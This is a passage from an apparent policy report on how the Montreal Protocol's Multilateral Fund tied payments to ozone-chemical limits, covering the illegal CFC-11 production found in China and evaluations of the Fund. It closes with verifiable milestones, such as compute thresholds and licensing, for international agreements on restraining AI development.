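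India relies on records to keep HCFC-22 meant as feedstock out of the refrigerant market. The chemical company SRF, which uses HCFC-22 only as feedstock, must record, report and certify all of that use, according to the IFC, the World Bank's sister organisation that lends to companies. Keeping records is cheaper than dismantling a plant, but someone has to keep checking them.

Feedstock plants also produce HFC-23, the greenhouse gas that factories once earned climate credits for destroying. The World Bank credits a Chinese support programme with cutting the share of HFC-23 that HCFC-22 producers released from 62.5% in 2013 to 2.2% in 2016. Yet scientists found that global HFC-23 emissions reached a record in 2018, and thought a large portion of them most likely came from China. Inside Climate News' *China Moves to Freeze Production of Climate Super-Pollutants* reports that plants outside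 a later subsidy programme could be releasing as much warming gas as 29 million cars if they destroy none of their HFC-23. Good results at subsidised plants may therefore not represent the whole industry.

### A few producers or thousands of users

China had 28 HCFC producers when its plan began. The industries that used HCFCs had tens of thousands of firms, according to Pick-upau's *China is the largest producer, consumer and exporter of HCFCs* (2011). An inspector can visit 28 chemical plants every year, but nobody can do that for every foam workshop and repair shop. Zhai Qing, then China's vice minister of environmental protection, called control of production the most effective way to eliminate these chemicals, as the International Institute of Refrigeration's *China announces HCFC shutdown* reported. (Some people make a similar case for controlling AI through chips.)

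Cutting production also helps countries that import the chemicals. Other developing countries used nearly half of China's HCFC output, according to the World Bank's *China Receives US$95 Million Grant to End Production of Ozone-Depleting Global-Warming Gases* (2013). A World Bank manager argued that a smaller supply would make it easier for more than 130 national programmes to meet their limits.

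Cutting production also costs less per kilogram than converting foam factories. In the first stage, the Fund paid $95 million to cut production by 58,864 tonnes, or about $1.60 per kilogram. The $73 million plan for polyurethane foam was to remove about 13,000 tonnes, at roughly $5.60 per kilogram. This comparison somewhat overstates the advantage of cutting production, because a foam maker needs new equipment to stay in business, whereas a chemical plant is paid for making less. The Fund also can't just choose the cheaper option, because if it pays a plant to stop making a kilogram of HCFC-141b, some foam maker has to manage without that kilogram and may need a grant as well.

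The World Bank warned that production and use have to fall together. If users convert faster than production falls, the chemicals become cheap and the remaining users have little reason to change. If production falls faster, users run short and someone may start producing illegally to supply them, since an illegal plant can earn more as the government closes legal ones.

Paying users has the opposite problem. It gives firms another way to make their products, but many firms are missed. Zhao and Ortolano found that more than 1,000 small Chinese foam makers had received nothing from the Fund in the 1990s, and many had never heard of it or of the need to cut CFCs. In the first HCFC stage, China signed grants with 60 foam makers. It expected to sign with about 200 more in the second stage, all using over 20 tonnes a year, though small and medium-sized firms accounted for most of the remaining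 use.

Governments can reach small users through their suppliers. Foam makers often buy ready-mixed chemicals from companies called system houses. India paid 15 of these companies to develop HCFC-free mixtures for their customers, according to UNDP. India has since banned HCFC-141b completely (Multilateral Fund, *A firsthand account*, 2025). China combined grants with bans on HCFC-141b in particular products, so firms without a grant had to convert at their own expense. A ban costs the Fund very little, but the smallest firms may struggle to pay for the conversion, and inspectors still have to find firms that ignore the ban.

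Most of the remaining HCFC use is in repair shops, which have no factory to convert. Repair work accounted for 58% of developing countries' HCFC consumption in 2024, and almost 94% outside China, according to EIA. A repair shop needs refrigerant as long as its customers keep their old air conditioners. Training and recycling can reduce how much it buys, but governments mainly control supply through the factories and importers that sell the refrigerant. Those controls don't cover unregistered plants, which were part of the problem when CFC-11 production resumed in China.

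## Finding violations after the last payment: CFC-11 in China

CFC-11 was once a standard gas for blowing insulating foam. Countries had reported almost no production since 2006, and the deadline for ending its use was 2010. But around 2013, somebody began making it on a large scale again. Scientists, rather than the Fund's verifiers, discovered this in 2018 by measuring the air. By then the CFC agreements had ended, so the Fund had no CFC tranche left to withhold.

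### What the air measurements showed

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the amount of CFC-11 in the air was still falling, but since 2013 only about half as fast as in the previous decade. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000. *More to offer from the Montreal protocol* (2024) describes this as an increase of about a quarter, to roughly 67,000 tonnes a year. Yang (2024), in *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements*, recounts the case partly from notes taken at the treaty's meetings.

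The calculation relies on the fact that the upper atmosphere destroys a small and roughly known share of the world's CFC-11 each year. Scientists measure how much the total changes, then work out the emissions:

emissions = change in the total + amount destroyed

Suppose the air holds 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and loses 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, every year. If the total falls by only 40,000 tonnes in a year, people must have emitted 60,000. If the true loss rate were 1.8%, emissions would be 50,000. But an error in the loss rate would shift every year's estimate in the same direction, so it would not produce a sudden rise.

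Two independent networks measured the increase, according to UNEP's *Summaries of presentations by members of the assessment panels*, a record of briefings to the parties in 2019. NOAA contributed 12 sites, and an international network called AGAGE contributed five.

Old foam and refrigerators also leak CFC-11, but they would have had to release an implausible amount to explain the higher emissions without new production. Feng's *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty* reported that the treaty's expert panel compared releasing 13,000 tonnes to scrapping 13 million large refrigerators every year. The panel later modelled emissions from old stocks under a wide range of assumptions, and none of the results matched the measurements after 2012.

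To find out where the gas came from, scientists needed stations close enough to detect separate plumes of polluted air. Gosan in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan both lie downwind of eastern China. When readings there jump, researchers use weather data to trace the air's path backwards. Suppose a model shows that emissions of 1,000 tonnes a year from one province would raise the reading at Gosan by one unit whenever the wind blows from there. If the reading rises by seven units, the province is probably emitting about 7,000 tonnes a year. In practice, researchers fit many readings to many possible sources at once, and any error in the modelled winds affects the result.

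Matthew Rigby and colleagues used this method in a *Nature* paper in May 2019. They found that eastern China had emitted 7,000 tonnes a year more CFC-11 in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mostly from around Shandong and Hebei. The standard deviation of this estimate was 3,000 tonnes, so there is about a one-in-three chance that the true increase is outside the range of 4,000 to 10,000 tonnes a year.

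Weighted by ozone-depleting potential, 7,000 tonnes of CFC-11 a year is about twice the amount of HCFCs that the Fund had agreed to pay $270 million to eliminate in the first stage of China's HCFC phase-out.

Eastern China accounted for at least 40–60% of the global rise in CFC-11 emissions, and nobody has established where the rest came from. Rigby's team found no significant increase in other regions with good monitoring coverage, but few stations could detect emissions from Africa, South America or the rest of Asia.

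### Why the official records missed it

The campaign group EIA followed up the *Nature* paper's tentative evidence of emissions from East Asia by buying chemical samples from Chinese sellers online. It found CFC-11 in ingredients for rigid polyurethane foam, which builders use as insulation. In July 2018 it published a report accusing 18 companies. EIA estimated that China had emitted between 10,307 and 12,165 tonnes of CFC-11 a year from 2012 to 2017, enough to explain most of the global rise.

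Foam makers seem to have used CFC-11 because it was cheaper. China tightened its fire and energy standards for buildings in 2012, and demand for insulation grew. The legal blowing agent, HCFC-141b, became scarcer and more expensive as China began to phase it out in 2013. Newer substitutes cost even more, and an industry insider told Feng that foreign companies had a monopoly on them. Foam makers could go back to CFC-11 with little technical difficulty.

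So the HCFC phase-out that the Fund was paying for probably helped create the market for illegal CFC-11. Switching from HCFC-141b to CFC-11 would also have looked like progress to a verifier checking China's HCFC limit. HCFC-141b has an ODP of 0.11, so a firm that replaced a tonne of it took 0.11 ODP tonnes off China's HCFC total while using up to a tonne of unreported CFC-11.

Routine verification compares licences, customs entries and company records, but with the CFC-11 limit at zero, there were none to compare. Inspectors could not easily spot the chemical in a workshop either, because foam makers bought it already mixed into a liquid called "white agent" and only a chemical test would reveal it. According to Yang, regulators had not expected CFC-11 to return and lacked the equipment and procedures to look for it. They closely monitored about 50 registered producers of ozone-depleting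 substances, but lacked the resources to monitor the many small firms in the foam industry as closely.

These mixtures could also carry CFC-11 across borders. Developing countries import up to 7,500 tonnes of HCFC-141b a year in premixed foam ingredients. A buyer might not have known if a seller had put CFC-11 in the drums without changing the label.

UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) describes the three illegal plants that Chinese authorities eventually found. All three used carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11.

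| Date | Site | Carbon tetrachloride found (tonnes) | CFC-11 found (tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | Behind a seafood workshop in Dandong, Liaoning | 145 | None listed |
| July 2018 | An idle plant at a machining firm in Mengzhou, Henan | 32.6 | 29.9 |
| May 2019 | An idle workshop at a resin maker in Bo'ai, Henan | 70 | 13 |

That much carbon tetrachloride would make about 220 tonnes of CFC-11. The expert panel estimated that producers made 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes each year from 2013 to 2017. (Production was much larger than emissions because most of the gas stays in the foam for years.) The stocks at the three sites don't include what the plants had already sold, but 220 tonnes is less than 1% of even the low estimate for a single year.

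The panel put the capacity of such "micro-scale" plants at between 100 and 2,000 tonnes a year. Making the estimated total would take 20 to 35 of the largest ones running at full capacity, and the panel thought it unlikely that small plants alone were responsible. It thought existing HCFC-22 or HFC-32 factories with spare capacity were also a likely source. If that is right, whoever made most of the CFC-11 may never have been caught.

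### China's objections and its response

EIA handed out its report at a meeting of the parties in Vienna in July 2018. China's delegation praised the *Nature* paper but objected strongly to EIA's accusations, calling them baseless and saying the group had gathered uncorroborated data through social media by illegal methods. The delegation also suggested that scientists alert governments informally before publishing, so that inspectors could act sooner.

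The early inspections gave China some support. EIA had sent the authorities the names of 19 firms in June and early July. By the time of the meeting, inspectors had found no sign of CFC-11 at nine of them, were waiting for a test result from one and were still investigating the other nine. In August the Chinese embassy in London said inspectors had found one firm using it. But these results don't clear the other firms, since a firm could have used up its stock before inspectors arrived.

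A Chinese industry association made a different objection in May 2019, after Rigby's paper came out. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) reports the association's calculation that the legal blowing agents China used from 2011 to 2017 matched the country's foam output, which left little room for CFC-11. The objection has some force, because China's starting point for HCFC-141b was about 53,500 actual tonnes, and an illegal trade of 40,000 to 70,000 tonnes, if it were all in China, would have rivalled the entire legal one. But a workshop that hides its CFC-11 also has reason to hide the foam it makes with it, so declared blowing agents and declared foam output would match however much CFC-11 the industry used. The air measurements are better evidence because they don't depend on anyone's declarations.

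The Chinese government acted quickly, whatever its delegates said. Between August and October 2018 it inspected 1,172 firms across the country and tested products at 394 of them with portable detectors. Yang reports that inspectors found CFC-11 in products from ten firms. China reported that, after laboratory retests, it fined six firms a total of 1.4 million yuan. The average fine, about 233,000 yuan, was modest for a firm that had been saving money on its main ingredient for years. In the summer of 2019 inspectors visited another 656 firms, tested products at 322 and sent samples from 37 to laboratories.

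In November 2018, China told the parties that its monitoring system was "extremely weak" and invited them to a seminar on enforcement. It also invited EIA, whose report it had condemned four months earlier.

The most useful reform was probably the control of carbon tetrachloride, a raw material for CFC-11, as the Peking University professor Hu Jianxin had recommended in 2018. Only 16 Chinese companies produced it, all as a by-product. From June 2019 the environment ministry kept inspectors at those companies every day, in two-week shifts, and ordered the companies to install meters that report output online. Operators can hide an illegal CFC-11 plant behind a seafood workshop, but they still need a supply of carbon tetrachloride. The Fund followed the same reasoning when it paid a few chemical producers to close, and this reform applied it one step further up the supply chain.

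Ten producers of HCFC-22 set up a hotline and offered rewards of 50,000 to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity. Lawful producers lose sales to illegal ones, so they have a reason to pay for tips.

Other changes took longer. The ministry did not clarify until September 2019 that making a substance without a permit is an offence even if China has phased it out and no longer issues permits for it. The government planned to finish revising its main regulation, with heavier fines, in 2020, but did not amend it until 2024. It also planned to start building its own air-monitoring stations in 2021, but in 2024 Yang was still urging China to develop a robust network.

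Emissions fell faster than the law changed. In November 2019, Montzka and the South Korean scientist Sunyoung Park gave the parties preliminary measurements for 2018 and 2019. The global concentration was falling faster again, and the plumes reaching Hawaii and South Korea carried less CFC-11. In 2021, Park and colleagues published a paper on the decline in emissions from eastern China. Global emissions were about 45,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 10,000, in 2019 and 2020. The drop was larger than the original rise of 13,000 tonnes a year, but both estimates have wide margins, and emissions from old products were expected to keep declining anyway.

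### What the Fund could still do

The Fund had no CFC tranche left to cut and no obvious claim to the money it had already paid. The World Bank could demand a refund only of money spent outside the terms of its agreement. A factory that took money to close, and did close, had done what it agreed to do, even if someone else later opened an illegal plant in another province.

China still had HCFC agreements with tranches to come. But the licensing condition and the penalty rate in the text that UNEP published covered only HCFCs, so neither applied to a revival of CFC-11.

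The Executive Committee discussed the case at length at its 83rd meeting, in 2019. According to UNEP's *Statement by the Chair of the Executive Committee of the Multilateral Fund*, the committee welcomed the measures China was taking and suggested more in decision 83/41, including hiring a consultant from outside the government to study which regulations or market conditions had led to the illegal production. China agreed to report back to the 84th and 86th meetings. The statement mentions no suspended tranche or funding cut, and Yang concludes that China avoided both a formal finding of responsibility and a penalty.

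The donors' remaining leverage was money the Committee had not yet approved. China could still receive up to $290 million more for ending its HCFC production, and a single donor could have delayed a new stage. This gave China good reason to look cooperative, whether or not anyone explicitly threatened a delay.

Japan came close to doing so in July 2018, when it told the parties that it might be difficult to keep supporting the Fund at its current level if developing countries were still producing CFC-11. This threat was clumsy because a smaller Fund would hurt every recipient. Samoa, which complained at the same meeting that violations by large producers would waste the efforts of small island states, could have lost money too.

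The treaty's non-compliance procedure was not well suited to the case either, because it relies on government-reported figures, and emissions estimates based on atmospheric measurements cannot simply replace them. China also destroyed the 42.9 tonnes of CFC-11 it found at the Henan plants, so even that amount may not have counted against it under the treaty's definition of production.

Holding back part of the money for longer would have helped only if the wait had been more than eight years, because the CFC deadline was January 2010 and the *Nature* paper appeared in May 2018. A country that borrowed $10 million at 5% while it waited eight years for payment would owe about $4.8 million in interest. Few governments would accept that without a larger grant.

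A cheaper option would be for the Committee to make each HCFC or HFC tranche depend on the country also maintaining its earlier phase-outs, and to say in advance what evidence would count. This would cost nothing while the country complies. The agreement would need to define the government's responsibility carefully, since no government can guarantee that nobody will run a secret plant. A fair test might be whether the government investigates credible evidence and shuts down any illegal production it finds. The condition would stop working after the last agreement, when the country has no more tranches to expect.

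### Failure or success?

One party told the others it was alarming that outsiders had caught the violation. It was right, because the Fund had paid for ozone units, licensing systems and verification reports for decades, and none of them detected an illegal industry that had run for about five years.

The opposite view is that the treaty worked. The world learned of the problem in May 2018, China was raiding factories by July, and emissions were falling within about a year, all without a formal penalty. Even EIA praised how quickly the parties tried to investigate, though it also called for deeper changes (Battesti, 2018). A public accusation of non-compliance might have made China more defensive and delayed the inspections.

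The timing suggests that the crackdown worked, though the price of HCFC-141b or fear of exposure may also have driven some firms back to legal chemicals. But much of the damage had already happened. The unexpected emissions between 2012 and 2019 totalled 120,000 to 440,000 tonnes. A further 146,000 to 1,320,000 tonnes went into foam, according to *More to offer from the Montreal protocol*, and will leak out over the coming decades. Three years after the discovery, EIA (2021) was still calling for research on that amount. Yang reports that the crackdown came early enough to avoid a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

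On balance, the case is better evidence that diplomatic pressure works than that conditional payment does. The pressure worked on a government that cared about its reputation, expected more money from the Fund and had the power to inspect a thousand firms in three months. North Korea's long run of violations shows that such pressure can achieve little elsewhere. Detection also depended on luck, because CFC-11 escapes into air that scientists in other countries can sample without anyone's permission. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace.

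### More stations, and the HFC-23 gap

Montzka's team could detect the global rise, but scientists could trace part of it only because two stations happened to be downwind. In 2019 the parties asked their scientific panel to identify the gaps in the network. Progress has been slow. The parties approved $400,000 in 2024 to assess possible sites, and an advisory committee had picked ten by November 2025. The parties then spent most of a week negotiating the next step, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025). They agreed to spend another $100,000 in 2026 and deleted the decision's whole preamble when they ran out of time.

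The larger sum came in July 2026, when the Executive Committee set aside $9.25 million for three regional pilot projects, or about $3.1 million each. It also approved $1.8 million to keep three existing stations running, according to the Multilateral Fund. Together, the pilots will cost about 2% of the $440 million that the Fund had provided by 2013 for China's earlier phase-out, so they are a cheap way to check work of that kind.

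A country can refuse to host a monitoring station, because the parties' decision provides for the "voluntary participation" of the countries concerned, according to UNEP's *Decisions adopted by the Thirty-Seventh Meeting of the Parties* (2025). A neighbour can host the station instead, as South Korea and Japan did, but a refusal matters more when the country is large and its winds blow mostly out to sea. Station measurements also can't be used to identify a particular factory. Someone still has to go to the region, buy samples and visit factories, and in 2018 a campaign group was the first to do so.

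The current dispute over HFC-23, the waste gas from HCFC-22 plants, shows that more data will not settle what the parties do. The Kigali Amendment requires countries to destroy the gas as far as practicable. Yet global emissions were about 17,200 tonnes in 2019 and 16,500 in 2020, some eight times what scientists had expected. In 2025 the treaty's panels estimated that emissions inferred from air measurements exceeded those they could account for by 9,600 to 13,300 tonnes. Tonne for tonne, HFC-23 has 14,700 times the warming effect of carbon dioxide, so the gap is equivalent to roughly 140 to 195 million tonnes of CO2.

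The gap opened around 2015, the year the market for HFC-23 credits ended. Some plants may have stopped destroying the gas when nobody paid them to, but the technical panel warned that any link between the two was speculative.

In November 2025 one delegation wanted to ask the panels for more detail on the discrepancy in eastern China. Others objected to naming a region, and after two days of argument the parties removed the reference to it. They asked for another update on the global gap. They also invited countries with HCFC-22 plants to explain voluntarily how they estimate their HFC-23 emissions, if they had not already done so.

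## Judging whether conditional payment worked

Developing countries have met nearly all of their limits on ozone-depleting chemicals, at least on paper. It is much harder to show that the Fund's money was the reason, and harder still to find out whether the conditions on the tranches achieved anything that the same money would not have achieved without them.

### Did countries meet their limits?

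The biggest test was the 2010 deadline for ending CFC consumption. When ICF International carried out its 2012 evaluation, every Article 5 country that had reported its 2010 figures had met the deadline, but any that missed it might also have reported late. All parties have since supplied their data for every year up to 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026).

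In 2024, developing countries reported zero consumption of halons and slightly negative consumption of CFCs, which can happen when a country destroys or exports old stock. They also reported no methyl bromide use that counts towards the limits, down from a baseline of 9,505 ODP tonnes. Success with methyl bromide was not assured, since ICF had warned in 2012 that up to 30 countries might need further cuts to meet the 2015 deadline.

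All these figures come from governments, and they looked just as good in the years when Chinese plants were secretly making CFC-11.

In 2024, 146 developing countries consumed 12,906 ODP tonnes of HCFCs, well within that year's limit but 11% more than the 2025 limit allows. By late August 2026, 104 of them had reported for 2025, and their combined consumption was 77% below baseline, compared with the 67.5% the treaty required. China cannot be among the 104, because its baseline alone is more than twice their combined baseline, so the 77% figure is a poor guide to the total for all developing countries. Two countries reported exceeding their limits, Congo with 3.58 ODP tonnes against a limit of 3.30 and Equatorial Guinea with 4.63 against 2.05. The Secretariat was waiting for both to explain.

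The early record on HFCs is worse. In December 2025 EIA compared the latest figures from 122 countries with their baselines and found 14 countries above them, 11 by at least 25%. Some of these figures were for 2023, the year before the freeze began, so not every excess was a violation. But Mali's consumption was still too high in 2025, about 5% above even the much higher baseline it has requested.

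### Did the Fund's money cause the cuts?

To judge whether conditional payment worked, an evaluator has to estimate how much of the ozone-depleting substances countries would have consumed without the money. The official evaluators mostly counted the tonnes that funded projects had removed and asked the people involved how well the Fund was working.

Kelly evaluated the Fund in 2004 for the World Bank's evaluation department, using documents, interviews and a visit to an Executive Committee meeting. Kelly reported that projects had ended 127,890 ODP tonnes of annual consumption. That total includes reductions at any factory that would have converted anyway. People involved with the Fund said the treaty would not have been on track without the Bank's help, though many of them had a stake in that answer.

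Kelly acknowledged that the early evidence was weak. The Fund had no formal monitoring and evaluation system until 1997. A Danish firm, COWIconsult, evaluated the Fund in 1995, but parties told Kelly that the firm's ties to the implementing agencies made it hard for it to judge them critically.

ICF International's first evaluation, in 2004, was mainly a review of management. The firm examined 23 areas, such as how the secretariat checked proposals and how the agencies handled cash, and graded each from one to five on its own judgement. It called the Fund very successful at phasing out chemicals and cited the same figure as Kelly, 127,890 tonnes. But ICF said projects approved through 2002 were expected to remove that amount, while Kelly said it was already gone. Anyone measuring the Fund's effect would need to know which was right.

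ICF's 2012 evaluation made more use of data. ICF calculated from the Fund's project database that projects had ended 256,153 ODP tonnes of consumption and 192,628 of production between 1993 and 2011. Completed projects had removed slightly more than planned and cost slightly less per tonne, although they took 31 months on average instead of the planned 20. This is good evidence that the Fund got what it paid for, but comparing a project with its own target cannot show what the factory would have done without a grant.

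The parties also did not set ICF up to be especially sceptical. They budgeted up to $200,000 for the work, and the terms of reference in the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXII/2* begin by stating that the Fund's achievements "have often been recognized by the international community". Eight governments, including the United States, Japan and India, sat on the panel guiding the work.

MOPAN, a network of governments that assesses international organisations, reviewed the Fund in 2020, shortly after evidence of unexplained CFC-11 emissions emerged. It thought the treaty's remaining targets, which run to 2047, should ensure continued international support for the Fund. That looks optimistic given the low contributions donors agreed in November 2026. In any case, assessing how well the Fund performs is different from estimating what countries would have done without its money.

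The study that came closest to a causal test concerned a different fund, the Global Environment Facility (GEF). The GEF gave about $183 million to 18 formerly communist countries that were not eligible for the Multilateral Fund, including Russia, Ukraine and Poland. The GEF Evaluation Office's *GEF Impact Evaluation of the Phase-Out of Ozone-Depleting Substances* (2009) compared consumption before and after the grants, with detailed case studies in four of the countries. It also looked at Brazil, Cameroon, Egypt and Romania, which the Multilateral Fund had supported.

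The 18 countries consumed about 304,000 ODP tonnes in 1986, 21,000 in 1996 and 1,665 in 2007, so about 94% of the fall had happened by 1996. The evaluators attributed much of the early decline to the economic collapse after communism, and argued that the grants stopped consumption from rising again as the economies recovered. They said the GEF had contributed to eliminating about 19,260 tonnes, nearly the entire fall after 1996.

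There is some evidence that the grants helped. Consumption kept falling while national income grew, so a weak economy cannot explain the later cuts. But nine of the 18 countries joined the European Union, which required strict ozone laws, and those nine performed better than the others. The evaluators had no control group. They wanted to run a regression of the effect of funding over time, but consumption data were missing for some years and only the World Bank could say how much it had paid out each year. They used correlations between funding, income and consumption instead, which cannot separate the effect of the grants from that of EU membership.

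The best evidence that money changed a government's behaviour comes from the negotiations over the Fund. According to Kelly, China and India agreed to ratify the treaty only if donors raised the Fund's opening budget from $160 million to $240 million. Donors did so, and both countries joined. China later became the world's largest CFC producer, so its membership mattered a great deal. This is evidence that money bought participation, but it does not show that later grants caused particular cuts.

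### What else could explain the phase-out?

If the treaty's limits caused the cuts, consumption should fall when limits take effect, whether or not anyone pays. Developed countries fit this pattern, since they had given up nearly all their CFCs by 1996 without grants from the Fund. Developing countries also fit it fairly well. In the 1990s, while they had no limits, their consumption of CFCs and halons was still higher than in 1986, even though the Fund was paying for conversions. It fell to almost nothing after the limits began.

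A limit can control consumption precisely. Qatar reported consuming 28.23 ODP tonnes of HCFCs in 2025, just under its limit of 28.24, presumably because its government set import quotas to match. But South Africa's consumption was 82% below its baseline that year and Sudan's was 95% below, so something besides the limit was reducing their consumption. Limits and money are also not entirely separate explanations, because some developing countries would probably not have accepted limits without the promise of money.

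Restrictions on trade with countries outside the treaty should mainly affect who joins, because a member that exceeds its limits can keep trading unless the parties suspend it. The restrictions probably encouraged governments to join, but China and India still held out for money.

The Ozone Secretariat's list of current obligations includes bans on trading CFCs, halons, methyl bromide and HCFCs with countries outside the relevant parts of the treaty, but no such ban for HFCs. Yet the great majority of parties have ratified the Kigali Amendment, which covers HFCs. Some may have been anticipating a rule that starts in 2033, under which a country that exports HFCs to non-parties must count those exports as its own consumption. But a trade restriction already in force was clearly not necessary for ratification.

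Cheap substitutes are a strong rival explanation for the phase-out. Kelly cites a 1993 World Bank report, which argued that ozone-depleting chemicals were not central to any economy and that replacing many of them cost little. If so, countries should have cut first where replacements were cheapest, and often by more than the treaty required. Large manufacturers did convert before repair shops and small firms, and HCFC consumption in 2024 was far below the limit. But the Fund also looked for the cheapest tonnes to cut first, so its grants would have produced much the same order of cuts.

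The cost of replacements varied across six recent HFC projects that EIA describes. In five of them, makers of refrigeration equipment switched to hydrocarbons, and their new products used 10–20% less energy. Because this saves customers money on electricity, the firms might eventually have switched without a grant. A grant was more likely to be decisive in the sixth project, at Hisense Kelon in China, because the newer type of chemical that replaced the HFC in refrigerator foam cost more, was less stable and had to be used in larger amounts.

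Global companies may also have spread the new technology without the Fund. If a multinational had already redesigned its refrigerators for Europe, it had little reason to keep an old design in Thailand. Foreign-owned factories and exporters should then have switched before local firms, wherever the Fund spent its money. Researchers could test this directly by sorting converted factories by owner and export share. Refrigerator makers in the transition economies provide indirect evidence. They told the GEF Evaluation Office that the grants arrived while their market was changing quickly and helped them stay competitive. These firms were under pressure to convert anyway, so the money may have brought the change forward by a few years.

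Most developing countries made no CFCs, so they also had to cut their use when their suppliers closed. Kelly quotes an ozone official in Mongolia who expected no more CFC-12 from Russia because Russian production had stopped in 2000. Kelly calculated that the closure projects in China, India and Russia would remove more than 71% of CFC production in developing and transition countries. This would explain why so many importing countries complied by the same deadline, whatever the terms of their own agreements. The Fund still deserves some credit, since it was paying China and India to close their plants. But its agreements with dozens of importing countries may have contributed less than those countries' compliance suggests.

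### Did the conditions add anything?

The World Bank, ICF and GEF evaluations do not isolate the effect of making payment conditional on national limits, and the indirect evidence is weak.

One approach is to compare the Fund's results before and after it moved to multi-year agreements. The table combines Kelly's totals for projects approved up to 2002 with ICF's totals for 1993–2011.

| Period | Consumption ended (ODP tonnes a year) | Production ended (ODP tonnes a year) |
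|---|---|---|
| 1993–2002, mostly single projects | 12,800 | 5,200 |
| 2003–2011, mostly agreements | 14,300 | 15,600 |

Consumption was phased out only about 11% faster in the second period, while production was phased out three times as fast. These figures are rough, because the two evaluations may have counted differently and some of the tonnes counted in the first period may not have been phased out until later. More importantly, the treaty's first real cuts for CFCs also came in the second period, so the pace should have increased under any system of payment. The Fund had also begun paying to close large chemical plants, which removes a lot of production at once.

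Costs are also a poor measure of whether the conditions worked. The Fund agreed to pay China $150 million to eliminate 45,000 tonnes of CFC production, or about $3.30 per kilogram, compared with an average of about $6.30 for everything it had approved by the time of Kelly's study. But closing a chemical plant is usually cheaper than re-equipping the factories that buy from it. Later HCFC agreements cost far more per ODP kilogram, mainly because each kilogram of HCFC does so little damage to ozone. Both cost differences reflect what the Fund was buying more than the conditions it set. The average project delay of 11 months is a poor measure too, because it does not separate payments with national conditions from those without.

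The threat of losing money for exceeding a limit is a poor explanation for why some countries cut faster than required. Governments may have been preparing for the much tighter HCFC limit in 2025, and a tranche that depended on that limit would have given them another reason to start early. But cheap substitutes and completed conversions would also have led to faster cuts.

EIA's figures on HFCs allow a crude comparison between countries with and without agreements. Of the 122 countries EIA examined, 14 were above their baselines, eight with approved plans and six without. The Committee had approved 73 plans by then. If all 73 countries were among the 122, then 11% of those with plans were above their baselines, compared with 12% of the rest. This is a weak test of tranche payments, because many of the plans were new, some of the consumption data probably predated them, and countries with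 fast-growing consumption may have been keener to get a plan. Still, the figures show no sign that signing an agreement quickly brings a country's consumption within its baseline.

A better test was possible in the early 2000s, because countries signed their first agreements in different years. A researcher could have measured how far each country was from its treaty limit before and after it signed, and compared the change with the change in countries still funded project by project. The comparison would have needed consistent records and some way to account for well-organised governments probably signing first. But in 2004 ICF noted that the Fund still had no standard system for reporting on and evaluating multi-year agreements.

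The evidence is strongest for requiring a government to have working controls before it gets paid. One of ICF's lessons was that a strong policy framework has to come before the phase-out. In the GEF's programme, the countries that later joined the EU generally passed their laws before the projects began or soon afterwards. Many of the others were slow to pass theirs, and the GEF Evaluation Office found that weak controls led to consumption above the treaty's limits for many years. EU candidates had other reasons to pass such laws and stronger institutions to enforce them, so the contrast probably overstates the effect. But it suggests that the Fund's requirement for licences and quotas may have done more good than its penalty clause, which the Committee has rarely used.

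The complete HCFC figures for 2025 should be more revealing than those for 2024, because many governments are no longer far below their limits. Some of these governments still have tranches to come, while others have received their last payment. If those still awaiting money stay within their limits noticeably more often, and the two groups are otherwise similar, that would be evidence that the threat of withholding money works.

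## Choosing AI milestones that can be verified

The Fund's agreements are based on one number, national consumption, which the parties defined before the Fund spent any money. Governments have no such number for AI restraint, which is a commitment to forgo or delay certain AI development.

In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development, in which AI systems help build better ones. The letter had 1,224 signatures when Mowshowitz quoted it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories wanted the means to slow down later and did not ask for a slowdown now. Fortune (2026) called their wording "slightly vague", and in November Leicht (2026) complained in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what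 pacing means or how it would work.

A government that pays for restraint might want another country to build no dangerous models, but a verifier can only check something narrower, such as the size of a training run. Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) that such technical rules may not capture the policy goal. A good milestone therefore has to be both checkable and worth paying for.

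### Why compute is the usual thing to count

Most proposals rely on counting compute, the computing capacity that companies use to train and run AI models. Training one of the most capable models takes thousands of specialised chips for several months, and those chips fill large buildings. Baker and colleagues considered other inputs, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space to track.

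The compute used in a training run is the number of chips multiplied by the speed of each, the share of that speed they achieve in practice, and the time they run. If 10,000 chips can each do 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, achieve 40% of that and run for 90 days, the total is about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

Like the treaty's definition of consumption, this threshold measures something a few large suppliers can report, and it leaves out small users. A country could still train a dangerous small or specialised model without coming near the threshold.

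The table compares five possible milestones. The timings are rough guesses.

| Milestone | Unit | Baseline | Main evidence | How soon | How a government could reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A law and licensing office in force | Legal provisions and licence decisions | Existing law | Published law, licence files, interviews | One to two years | Repeal the law or stop enforcing it |
| Chips and data centres declared and open to inspection | Chips, converted to a common standard | The stock on a set date | Sales records, inspections, satellite images | About a year | Refuse entry to inspectors |
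| Capacity shut down or removed | The same | The verified register | Inspectors on site | Weeks after the register is complete | Switch the chips back on or buy new ones |
| No training run above a set size | Operations per run | A fixed ceiling | Sensors, repeated calculations, staff reports | Partly now, reliably only after more research | Start a larger run |
| A wait before a stronger model helps build the next | Days | No wait | Evaluators inside the company, usage logs | Now, in a willing company | Use the model early |

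### A law and a licensing office

A government could require companies to declare large data centres and get a licence for large training runs, and it could set up an office to run the system. The Fund had a similar requirement for licences and quotas, which may have done more good than the penalty clause.

Verifying this milestone needs no new technology. A foreign verifier can read the law, confirm that the office has staff and a budget, and examine a sample of its decisions. The main risk is that the law has little effect, like most of China's early ozone policies. The milestone should therefore include evidence that the law is being used, such as completed inspections. It should not require the office to have refused a licence, because the office might then refuse one just to qualify.

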